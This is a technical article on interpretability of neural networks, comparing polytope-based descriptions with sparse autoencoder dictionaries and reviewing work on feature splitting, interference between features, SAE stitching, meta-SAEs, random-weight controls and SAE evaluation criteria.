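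At the other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible activation vector, which is the position of someone who explains a network by listing its states. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and the SAEs see sequences of 128, so D is 50,257¹²⁸. The formula then gives about 2,006 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, which does not follow from their formula.)

The formula counts only the bits needed to point to the right entry, so the comparison of 2,006 bits for the list against 1,405 understates how much worse the list is. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself because that number stays fixed as the data grow. This is reasonable for 25,000 latents, but not for a dictionary with an entry per input, which grows with the data.

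Their toy model of feature splitting shows that sparse dictionaries can develop the same fault. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, independently. An SAE can learn one latent for each feature, or three latents that are never on together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. The three-latent dictionary reconstructs equally well and has a lower L0 (0.19 against 0.20), so a training objective that rewards only sparsity favours it. Description length slightly favours the two-latent dictionary, at about 0.94 bits against 0.95. But if A and B usually occur together, say on 9% of inputs, the three-latent dictionary has both the lower L0 and the shorter description length, about 0.60 bits. Whether a combination should have its own latent therefore depends on how often it occurs.

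### Directions in the space of activation patterns

In the forum, Sharkey agreed that decomposition was a major question that researchers would have to answer before polytopes could be really useful. He and his co-authors had chosen clustering to show that small regions have one meaning. As he had said about the table references, one meaning at one level of abstraction can still be a combination of features at a lower level. For example, clustering will find "duck on a sunny day" as a single meaning, but it will not help separate "duck" from "sunny day".

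As a possible remedy, the commenter had already guessed that sunny photographs might share a subset of neurons that tend to be in the same state, and that moving those neurons towards that state could make the duck photograph sunnier. Sharkey similarly proposed looking for directions in the space of activation patterns instead of activation vectors. He described these as directions in "pathway-space" because a pattern over several layers records the route an input takes through the network. In their paper, Black and colleagues make the same suggestion, to learn an overcomplete list of directions from the patterns instead of clustering them.

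If these directions share no neurons, their activation patterns add. Suppose sunshine switches on neurons 1 and 2 out of six, and a duck switches on neurons 4 and 5. The patterns (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) add up to (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0), which is the pattern for a duck in sunshine.

Sharkey strongly expected that real directions would interact, and he did not know how to get around it. The car-wheel example from the first section shows what can go wrong. Cat ears and car wheels both activate neuron A, and dog noses and car wheels both activate neuron B. Let each respond with strength 1, and let a later neuron C be on when A + B exceeds 1.5. Listing the three neurons in order, the patterns are:

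| Picture contains | Sum of the separate patterns | Actual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| cat ear | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| dog nose | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| car wheel | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| cat ear and dog nose | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| car wheel and cat ear | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The ear and the nose together switch on the wheel neuron, although neither does so alone. Adding an ear to a picture of a wheel does not change the activation pattern, because neuron A is already on. Both failures occur because neurons serve several features, as they do in superposition.

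Nobody appears to have published the dictionary of activation patterns that Sharkey had in mind. A later forum post, *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*, is perhaps the closest work. It proposes that deep networks contain an implicitly linear model, recoverable by a form of gradient denoising, and relates this model to the space of paths through the network. Its main demonstration uses ResNet50, an image classifier, so whether the method works on language models remains open. The post also focuses on explaining individual outputs and does not settle whether path directions add.

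### What different polytopes have in common

The objection holds if polytopes are treated as indivisible labels, but an activation pattern also records which side of each boundary the input is on. Fixing the states of three neurons in a layer and letting the rest vary gives a larger region containing every polytope in which those three neurons have those states.

If one neuron were on exactly for sunny photographs, all sunny photographs would lie in the half-space where it is on. Twenty such neurons, each for a different property, would distinguish all 1,048,576 combinations with 20 binary digits, the same number of values that 20 directions would need. So the large count in the objection comes from treating each cell as a separate item, and it goes away if the individual boundaries have meanings.

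The affine maps of different polytopes also share parts. Each active neuron contributes one rank-one term, so a layer of 3,072 ReLU neurons would build all its maps from the same 3,072 terms. Two polytopes in which the same 900 neurons are on share at least those 900 terms. A forum reader made the related point that the 2ᴺ maps cannot be arbitrary, because neighbouring polytopes have very similar maps. Sharkey replied that neighbours can still differ by an arbitrarily large amount if nothing limits the size of the weights. Sharing terms works less well with more layers, because a neuron's term changes with the state of the later neurons.

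However, these shared parts are the neurons, and neurons are polysemantic. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to both dog noses and metal poles, so its half-space groups inputs that share nothing useful for interpretation. The objection therefore survives in a weaker form, because polytopes do have parts, but those parts are the neurons that researchers abandoned as units when they turned to directions.

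Small groups of neurons may be easier to interpret than single ones. In the car-wheel example, "A on" and "B on" are each ambiguous, while "A and B both on" usually means a wheel. But the right groups are hard to find, because a layer of 3,072 neurons has about 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples. Even a good pair has exceptions, as the ear-and-nose picture shows. Later work looks for better units instead, either by forming regions from a chosen subset of an SAE's latents or by splitting the weight matrices into parameter subcomponents.

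### Interference between active features

The complaint about interference in the 2022 paper doubles as a counter-argument, because it implies that directions do not combine as neatly as the duck example suggests. Suppose the features in a set S are active, feature j with direction $d_j$ and strength $a_j$. The next layer's neuron i computes

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{j \in S} a_j\,(v_i \cdot d_j) + b_i\Big)$$

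The sum inside the maximum splits into one contribution per feature, but the maximum itself does not. With a bias of −1.5, a cat ear that contributes 1 gives zero output, and so does a dog nose that contributes 1, but together they give 0.5. The effect of each feature alone therefore doesn't determine their effect together. As Black and colleagues pointed out, if every combination interacts differently with the thresholds, every combination behaves like a separate feature. In that case, clustering, which has one entry per combination, looks more reasonable.

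The argument also limits the usefulness of independent additivity. Ayonrinde and colleagues hold that someone who intervenes on one feature can understand the effect without understanding the others. This is true of the reconstructed activation vector, which moves by a multiple of the feature's decoder vector whatever else is active. But the effect on later layers can depend on the other features, because the same change can push a neuron over its threshold in one context and not in another.

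Directions still have an advantage over polytopes. A person with the list of directions has a rule that works for combinations nobody has seen: add the contributions, add the bias, and replace negative numbers with zero. With five active features and 3,072 neurons, that takes 15,360 products, which a computer calculates instantly, though a human-readable account of the result is still missing. A bare list of polytopes provides no such rule for a cell that is not on it. Black and colleagues did, however, expect the interactions in these combinations to have statistical and geometric structure that people might come to understand.

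One can say fairly exactly when interference is negligible for a given neuron, which is the case in which they accepted that directions might suffice. Let s be the contribution of the feature it is supposed to detect, b its bias and r the total contribution of everything else. The neuron is on when s + r + b is positive, so interference cannot change its state if

$$|r| < |s + b|$$

If k other features are active with strengths of at most a, and each overlaps with the neuron's weights by at most μ ($|v_i \cdot d_j| \le \mu$), then |r| is at most kaμ. For example, if a neuron has bias −0.5 and its feature contributes 1 when present and 0 when absent, the margin is 0.5 in both cases. With overlaps of at most 0.1 and strengths of 1, four other features cannot flip the neuron, but six can if they all push its input toward the threshold.

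The active features usually won't all push the same way, so the typical interference is smaller than the worst case. As a rough estimate for a model the size of GPT-2 small, two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√768, or about 0.036. With 65 features active at strength 1, the number of latents active in the SAE above, the worst case at that overlap would be 2.3, but the typical total is √65 × 0.036, or about 0.29. If the total is roughly normally distributed, it would exceed the margin of 0.5 in the harmful direction about 4% of the time, which would put some 130 of 3,072 such neurons in the wrong state for any one input.

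Real networks may differ from this calculation. Training can place features that often occur together at wide angles to each other and raise thresholds to give neurons larger margins, while closely related features, such as those for different animals, may overlap more than random ones. A neuron that has only just crossed its threshold also outputs a small number, so a wrong prediction about its state may cause little error. Directions are therefore good enough when few features are active at once, their overlaps are small relative to the neurons' margins, and the remaining errors have little effect on later layers.

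Some indirect evidence suggests that trained networks are often in this regime. In *DL models are secretly linear* (2023), Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the polytope paper, collected signs that representations are almost completely linear. Linear probes recover a fair amount of information, researchers can often delete a concept by erasing a linear subspace, and adding together separately trained weight updates works about as expected. He thought little besides superposition stood in the way of a mechanistic understanding.

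That conflicts with the paper Millidge had co-written about six months earlier, which argued that a full list of directions would not be enough. His evidence does not quite settle the disagreement, because it shows that people can read and edit representations linearly, whereas the interference argument is about what the next layer does with a new mixture. He called the evidence circumstantial and admitted that researchers may find mostly linear structure because it is the only kind they can easily notice.

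### Later versions of the objection

By 2024 the objection was mainly about the length of descriptions. In *Sparsify*, a research agenda, Sharkey (2024) judged ways of splitting up a network by the accuracy and length of the descriptions they produce. He had helped to propose polytopes as a unit, but he now rejected them because he thought their mathematical descriptions were much too long, even though they might capture a network's nonlinear structure more accurately than directions. He favoured SAEs partly because, unlike clustering, they split activation vectors into components that combine.

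A commenter on the agenda objected that a short description of each input is the wrong goal, since a dictionary big enough to give every input its own latent would meet it and be useless. Sharkey answered that such a description grows in proportion to the dataset. If a new input combines circuits that researchers have already described, it adds little to the description. This repeats the duck argument and adds a reason why reuse matters even to someone who cares only about description length.

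A more recent objection concerns the dictionaries. *PolySAE* (2026) starts from the fact that the weighted sum in a standard SAE's decoder cannot represent nonlinear composition, where the whole differs from the sum of its parts. For example, the meaning of "hot dog" is not the meaning of "hot" plus the meaning of "dog". The proposed model keeps the ordinary encoder but uses a polynomial decoder, so that products of latents can also contribute to the output. Because 25,000 latents form more than 312 million pairs, giving each pair its own vector would take far too many parameters, and the model needs a more compact way to capture the interactions.

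This remedy gives up some of the independent additivity that made dictionaries attractive. Of the decoder designs that Ayonrinde and colleagues compared, they judged only the nonlinear decoder incompatible with this property, because what a latent adds to the output then depends on which other latents are on. A handful of interaction terms would be tolerable, since a person could learn them as exceptions. But if a faithful account of a layer needed millions of them, the dictionary would start to resemble the list of combinations that made polytopes unattractive.

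## Why sparse autoencoders were adopted, and whether their latents are basic units

Three of the researchers who proposed polytopes helped bring sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into interpretability. In December 2022, about three months after the polytope paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on recovering features from superposition. They made artificial activation vectors by adding up a few directions from a known list, trained SAEs on the vectors alone, and compared the decoder vectors with the list. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Their SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly, provided there were enough latents and the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong.

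The features of a real network aren't known in advance, so researchers who moved from artificial data to language models had to judge the latents indirectly. Much of the later dispute is about whether their methods for doing so are good enough.

### From artificial data to language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart, Sharkey and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open language models whose activation vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries. In the main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many latents as the activation vector had entries.

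The latents were scored automatically. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and describes what they have in common. Given only this description, the model then predicts how active the latent will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. One latent described as responding to words that begin with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

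In the early layers, the latents scored much higher on average than individual entries of the activation vector, random directions, or the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA looks for the directions of greatest variation, and ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the latents were barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that late latents may be best explained by their effect on the output, which the scoring model was not given.

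"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" tested whether SAE latents affect a network's behaviour. Pythia-410M had to complete a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, where the right answer is "Bob". The model was first run on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and its latents at layer 11 were recorded. It was then run on the original sentence with selected latents changed to the recorded values, which should move the prediction towards "Vanessa". Reaching a given closeness to the target prediction took fewer and smaller changes with SAE latents than with PCA directions. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the gain came from sparsity. However, the sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activation vectors less accurately and could not get as close to the target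 no matter how many latents were changed.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 ReLU neurons of a one-layer transformer. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they examined the one with 4,096 latents in detail. When they replaced the neurons' activations with that SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neurons provide. With the largest dictionary and a weaker sparsity penalty, it kept 94.5%. They warned against reading too much into such percentages, because they expected each further gain to require more and more latents.

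The latents' effects on the output were also easier to describe than the neurons' effects. A language model was given a description of a latent or neuron and judged whether that unit makes a certain next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. When Bricken and colleagues held a latent at a high value while the model they were studying wrote text, the text matched the latent's description.

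In 2024 large AI companies scaled the method up. At Anthropic, Adly Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. At OpenAI, Leo Gao and colleagues studied how SAEs scale, using the TopK selection rule. At Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU SAEs, and Tom Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, so that other researchers could use them without training their own.

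The new selection rules were a response to a defect in the original penalty, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Penalising the sum of the latents' values also pushes down the values of latents that ought to be active. Suppose a feature of strength a lies along one decoder vector of length 1, and the SAE gives that latent the value c. The loss is

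$$(a - c)^2 + \lambda c$$

which is smallest at c = a − λ/2. The latent comes out too small by λ/2 whatever the strength of the feature, and a feature weaker than λ/2 vanishes. TopK avoids this but forces the same number of latents on every input. JumpReLU lets the number vary from input to input, but researchers have to search for a penalty that gives the sparsity they want.

### The reasons for preferring dictionaries

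Bricken and colleagues said they used sparse autoencoders mainly because the volume of a model's possible internal states grows exponentially with the model's size. They saw no way to understand, search or enumerate that volume without splitting it into independent components. Their paper does not discuss polytopes, but the argument applies directly to them, since a list of polytopes is one way of enumerating states.

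They also gave two reasons for choosing SAEs over older methods of dictionary learning. First, an SAE can train on billions of examples, and they thought it would take that many to find the features of a model trained on varied text. Second, they worried that the older methods were too powerful. No known algorithm can, in general, efficiently recover the exact sparse combination behind an activation vector, so a method that searches hard for it might find features that the network itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder is much like an ordinary layer of neurons, so it should be about as good at reading features as the network is.

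Another stated reason for adopting sparse autoencoders was that their latents have practical uses. Once a latent has a description, a person can monitor the network for it, change its value and predict the effect, or check whether the network uses a property in a given answer. It is a fairly safe inference that polytopes are less suited to these uses. Black and colleagues judged their clusters by inspection, and a cluster has no strength to increase. Moving an activation vector to the centre of another cluster would replace everything the vector represents, whereas raising one latent adds a multiple of one vector and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

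Another way to avoid the problem would be to train networks without superposition. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time on this but gave it up because neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. In their example, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

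### Smooth activations and attention

Current language models are also a poor fit for exact polytopes. Black and colleagues listed this as an unsolved problem. None of the early SAE papers gives this poor fit as a reason for preferring dictionaries, so we can only infer that it influenced the field. It cannot have been the deciding reason for Bricken and colleagues, because they studied ReLU neurons, which have exact polytopes.

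GPT-2 and many later models use GELU, which returns zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A ReLU neuron passes on either all of z or none of it, while a GELU neuron passes on a fraction Φ(z). The fraction is 0.999 at z = 3, so the neuron is almost fully on. It is 0.69 at z = 0.5 and 0.31 at z = −0.5, so the neuron is partly on at both.

Black and colleagues noted that soft versions of polytopes exist for such functions, namely the probabilistic extension described in the first section. For a single layer, the output is

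$$y = \sum_i p_i\, u_i (v_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad p_i = \Phi(v_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

If every $p_i$ is close to 0 or 1, this is nearly the affine map of an ordinary polytope. But the $p_i$ change continuously with $x$, so nearby inputs no longer share exactly the same map. The on/off patterns that Black and colleagues clustered in GPT-2 small were therefore already an approximation.

Attention is a harder case. An attention layer scores how much one position in a text should read from another by taking the dot product of two vectors, one computed from each position. It turns these scores into weights and uses the weights to mix a third set of vectors, also computed from the activation vectors. Even if the layer used the raw scores as weights, its output would contain products of three quantities that each double when all the activation vectors double, so the output would be eight times as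 large. Such a function isn't affine on any region, however small. With the attention weights held fixed, the rest of the layer is linear, but the weights change from one input to the next.

An SAE avoids both difficulties because it only needs activation vectors, whatever functions produced them. Its encoder has sharp thresholds, so the encoder's polytopes are exact even where the network's are blurred. But because an SAE only reconstructs activation vectors, it does not explain the attention or GELU neurons that produced them. Transcoders partly address this limitation.

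### Feature splitting

These advantages do not show that the network is built out of latents. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Their own results gave one reason for doubt, because the latents changed with the size of the dictionary.

Their example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, which responded mostly to letters, mostly to digits, and to strings that decode into readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more. Another large dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Small dictionaries, by contrast, had latents that were active for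 every occurrence of a single token, such as a capital P at the start of a word. In a larger dictionary, the latent for P split into many, each for P in a particular context.

Feature splitting need not be a problem if, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, there is an ideal set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return with an unlimited dictionary size. A smaller dictionary would then summarize those features, with each latent standing for a family of similar ones, and choosing the correct size would matter less. However, some latents both split and merged with others when moving from a smaller dictionary to a larger one, which does not fit well with the idea that a larger dictionary only adds detail.

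### Adding and swapping latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues, again including Sharkey, tested the conjecture directly. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller ones). The polytopes of a ReLU network would meet the first two requirements, because the weights determine them and their affine maps reproduce the network exactly. But a person cannot combine polytopes. Dictionaries do offer parts that can be combined, so the question is whether dictionaries meet the three requirements.

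For completeness, Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs that had been trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per active latent, so one can take terms out or put in terms from another SAE without retraining. They called this SAE stitching. To get from a small SAE to a larger one, they did the following:

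1. For each latent of the larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder vector in the smaller one, measured by cosine similarity.
2. If the similarity was below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma), they classed the latent as novel. Otherwise they classed it as a reconstruction latent, meaning that it covers roughly the same ground as something in the smaller SAE.
3. They added the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. The reconstruction improved on average, and L0 rose.
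4. They connected each reconstruction latent to the latents it resembled in the smaller SAE, and swapped each connected group for its counterpart. The reconstruction improved again on average, and L0 fell.

These steps turn the smaller SAE into the larger one, a result reported for four successive doublings, from 768 to 12,288 latents.

Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, because adding them alongside would represent the same information twice and make the reconstruction worse. Novel latents are evidence that the smaller dictionary was missing something. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29 on inputs where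 this latent was active and 2.70 on the rest, a gap of 0.59, compared with a gap of 0.29 for the larger SAE.

The smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the classification into novel and reconstruction latents looks reasonable on average, though the threshold is a heuristic. It is less clear whether a larger dictionary would be complete. Going from 768 to 98,304 latents reduced the reconstruction error from 2.72 to 1.14, but the first doubling reduced it by 0.50 and the last by only 0.07. The dictionaries may have been close to containing everything an SAE can find, or the remaining features may have been so rare that each new latent helped very little. Leask and colleagues note that they did not test SAEs as large as those Templeton's team trained.

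### Latents made of other latents

Some of the evidence on whether latents are basic units came from the same experiment. Some reconstruction latents resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, so they looked like combinations of those latents rather than finer versions of one.

Training for sparsity encourages such combinations. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents, one per colour and one per shape, needs two active latents for a blue square. A dictionary of nine latents, one per coloured shape, needs only one. It reconstructs just as well, so it scores better on the training objective if there is room for the extra latents. The toy model of Ayonrinde and colleagues had the same fault. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary with one latent per coloured shape would need 100 latents instead of 20, and it would be partway to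 the list of combinations that made polytopes hard to use.

To see whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which learns to rebuild the decoder vectors of another SAE instead of activation vectors. It rebuilds each decoder vector as a sum of a few learned directions called meta-latents. They trained it on the decoder vectors of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active for each decoder vector.

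A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The meta-latents for the Android operating system included mobile phones and operating systems, but also a less apt one for Californian cities.

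Leask and colleagues checked that the decompositions carry information about the latents. They gave a language model the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and had it pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's vector with the most similar vector from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Latents in a large dictionary therefore seem to consist, to a considerable extent, of latents from a small one.

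The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder vectors. That is a lot for four directions per vector, since by a rough estimate, four directions from a list of this size could capture no more than about a tenth of the variance of random vectors with 768 entries. But nearly half the variance is unexplained, so the Einstein latent could be the sum of its parts plus an error, or it could also contain a component specific to Einstein.

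Even a perfect decomposition would show only that the Einstein vector lies along a sum of other vectors, which is a fact about the dictionary's geometry. A later neuron might still respond only when all the parts are present, and produce an effect that none of them produces alone, such as a higher probability for "relativity". The combination would then be a unit for the next layer, although it is not atomic as a vector. This is the interference problem from the previous section.

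Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, but they did not claim that canonical units are impossible. Researchers have since also checked for feature splitting in methods that decompose a network's parameters.

### Dictionaries from different training runs

A set of units that depends on the random starting point of training is not unique. In an encouraging early test, Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers with different random seeds, trained an SAE on each, and looked for the closest match to each latent of the first SAE in the second. The median correlation between the activity of a latent and that of its match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the neurons of the two transformers. Bricken and colleagues took the latents' greater reproducibility as a sign that features have some existence beyond individual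 models.

At the median correlation of 0.72, one latent accounts for only about half the variance in the other's activity (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Latents with similar activity also did not always have similar effects. Two latents that responded to an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE had a correlation of 0.98 in activity, but their direct effects on the output tokens were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and they differed in many small effects on tokens that were unlikely anyway. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the effects by the tokens that actually came next, similarity in effects matched similarity in activity much better.

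The experiment changed the transformer and the SAE together, so it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the SAE alone. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose changed only the SAE's random starting weights, and the SAEs still learned different features. The network's own features cannot have changed, so the differences must come from the dictionary.

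The toy model of feature splitting suggests one cause, because its dictionaries with two and three latents did almost equally well. If many dictionaries are almost equally good by the training objective, the starting point may determine which one training reaches. A dictionary of limited size also has to split some features and leave others whole, and different ways of doing this may be about equally good. Two dictionaries can then both be accurate while dividing the features differently, and neither division is built into the network.

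### Latents from networks with random weights

A commenter on the polytope paper pointed out that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights. Researchers can likewise train an SAE on the activation vectors of a random network. If its latents get automated interpretability scores as high as those of a trained network's latents, the scores are poor evidence about what the trained network learned.

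Heap and colleagues ran this comparison on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Besides the trained models, they used versions with the weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance, versions that kept only the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output), and the models before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise for every token, so that no token had a consistent representation. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries and 32 latents active at a time.

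They scored 100 latents from each SAE using fuzzing. In this method, one language model describes the latent, and a second language model call is used to predict whether the tokens marked in a passage are ones where a latent with that description would be active. In many settings, the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained model, while the control stayed near chance. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

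The latents themselves did differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, latents at every layer tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe and so gives them high scores. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, they also found many latents for single tokens, and they could make little sense of the other latents.

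A random network can have interpretable latents because its input text already has sparse structure. If the inputs are sums of a few feature directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is again a sum of a few directions with the same sparse z. Heap and colleagues showed in toy models that random networks with ReLU neurons can also preserve this structure, and may strengthen it, but they did not settle which effect matters most in transformers.

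They conclude only that a high average score does not prove that an SAE has found something the network learned, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. The 2022 polytope experiments used an untrained network as a control for boundary density, but not for the clusters.

### Linear probes and the use of dictionaries for discovery

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had produced Gemma Scope, reported disappointing results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The usual tool for this task is a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples. A probe on the raw activation vectors did better than probes restricted to SAE latents, particularly on kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

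The result counts against the hope that a dictionary would contain each concept people care about as one latent or a few. It is weaker evidence about whether latents are basic units, because "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many things that the network represents separately. The comparison also favours probes because someone has already chosen the concept and labelled the examples. An SAE is trained without this information, and a probe on its latents cannot use anything lost in the reconstruction.

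Defenders of dictionaries can accept all this and still value them for discovery. For example, nobody set out to find the third base64 latent, and its purpose was unclear until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to a row of spaces. That led them to check the other examples, where they found strings that decode to readable text. A linear probe could have confirmed that the network represents this property, but only after someone had thought to test for it.

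Leask and colleagues took a similar position. Since no dictionary size is right for everything, they recommended trying several for each task, such as probing, steering or removing knowledge from a model. This gives up the claim that latents are the network's own parts, and it weakens one of the complaints against polytopes. If researchers may choose a unit for its usefulness, polytopes don't have to be the uniquely correct unit either, as long as they help answer some question that directions are poorly suited to.

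### Better measurements and the atomic interpretable unit

Other researchers think the problem lies partly in how people train and measure SAEs. Heap and colleagues recommended measuring how abstract an SAE's latents are and comparing every SAE with one trained on a random network. PolySAE's polynomial decoder, described in the previous section, is meant to improve the design.

Another proposal starts from the purpose of the units. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argued that researchers had been adding one metric after another without saying what they were for. They proposed that the latents should form a basis of atomic interpretable units, by which they mean a set of coordinates to which one can assign responsibility for the network's output in a way that makes sense to people. They derive five criteria from this:

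- No two latents represent the same concept.
- The latents cover all the relevant concepts.
- Each latent represents only one concept.
- No latent goes unused.
- Few latents are active on any one input.

Under the first four, latents and concepts should match one to one. The fifth is for the reader's benefit, because an explanation with a thousand terms would be of little use even if each term were clear.

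Zhang and Wang also changed the way of averaging. Most evaluations give each latent equal weight, but a few latents account for much of the activity. They measure a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the value of latent i. In the SAEs they evaluated, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation. If all the latents in a dictionary of 4,000 contributed equally, ten of them would supply 0.25%. Across hundreds of SAEs, the dominant latents were less interpretable than the others and more redundant, meaning that other latents had nearly identical decoder vectors. An SAE can therefore have a good average score while the latents that appear in most explanations are the poor ones.

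They also found that sparser SAEs tend to have more dominant latents, in 17 of the 18 groups of GPT-2 small SAEs they compared. They ask whether stronger sparsity splits activation vectors into finer units or mostly suppresses the minor latents. Part of the trend may be arithmetic, because the average share is 5% with 20 active latents and 2.5% with 40. A latent that is always on would gain share as the others drop out, even if its own value stayed the same.

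Testing on random tokens can also miss a latent's second meaning when the latent rarely activates. Suppose a latent responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If an evaluator tests the description "mentions of Socrates" on 100 random tokens, there is about a 1% chance that any of them activates the latent. The description would usually pass, because it correctly predicts no activity on all 100 tokens, and the evaluator wouldn't discover that the latent also responds to Los Angeles.

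Zhang and Wang use "atomic" in a weaker sense than Leask and colleagues, for whom a unit is atomic if it does not break down into smaller ones. For Zhang and Wang, a unit is atomic if the explanation does not break it down further, and whether a latent has one meaning depends on the chosen concepts and how fine they are. In the coloured shapes example, if the concepts are three colours and three shapes, the dictionary with six latents meets all five criteria. If the concepts are the nine coloured shapes, the dictionary with nine latents also meets them, with fewer active latents. The criteria can show that a dictionary is bad for a given purpose, but they do not determine which of these two dictionaries matches the network.

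Zhang and Wang say that their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal explanations, which also depend on whether later layers use a latent in a given context. A dictionary could meet all five criteria and still contain latents that no later layer uses. Dominance does not measure this use, since a latent with a large value may have little effect on the output.

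## The polytopes that a sparse autoencoder's encoder defines

A sparse autoencoder's encoder divides activation space into polytopes, so researchers who use latents as their units are working with regions as well as directions. The shapes of those regions limit which concepts a latent can pick out.

### Half-spaces and their intersections

Let $w_i$ be row i of $W_{enc}$, $b_i$ the matching bias and $u_i$ the decoder vector of latent i. The latent's score on an activation vector x is $w_i \cdot x + b_i$. Under JumpReLU, latent i is on when its score exceeds the threshold τ. The points where the score equals τ form a flat boundary, so the latent is on in one half-space and off in the other. ReLU follows the same rule with τ = 0.

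As in a ReLU layer, the inputs that share an activation pattern fill a polytope, on which the SAE applies one affine map. The map's matrix is the sum of the rank-one terms $u_i w_i^T$ for the active latents. If 65 latents are active on a 768-dimensional activation vector from GPT-2 small, the matrix has rank at most 65. The directions orthogonal to all the active encoder rows form a subspace of at least 703 dimensions. Moving the activation vector within that subspace leaves the reconstruction unchanged until another latent turns on.

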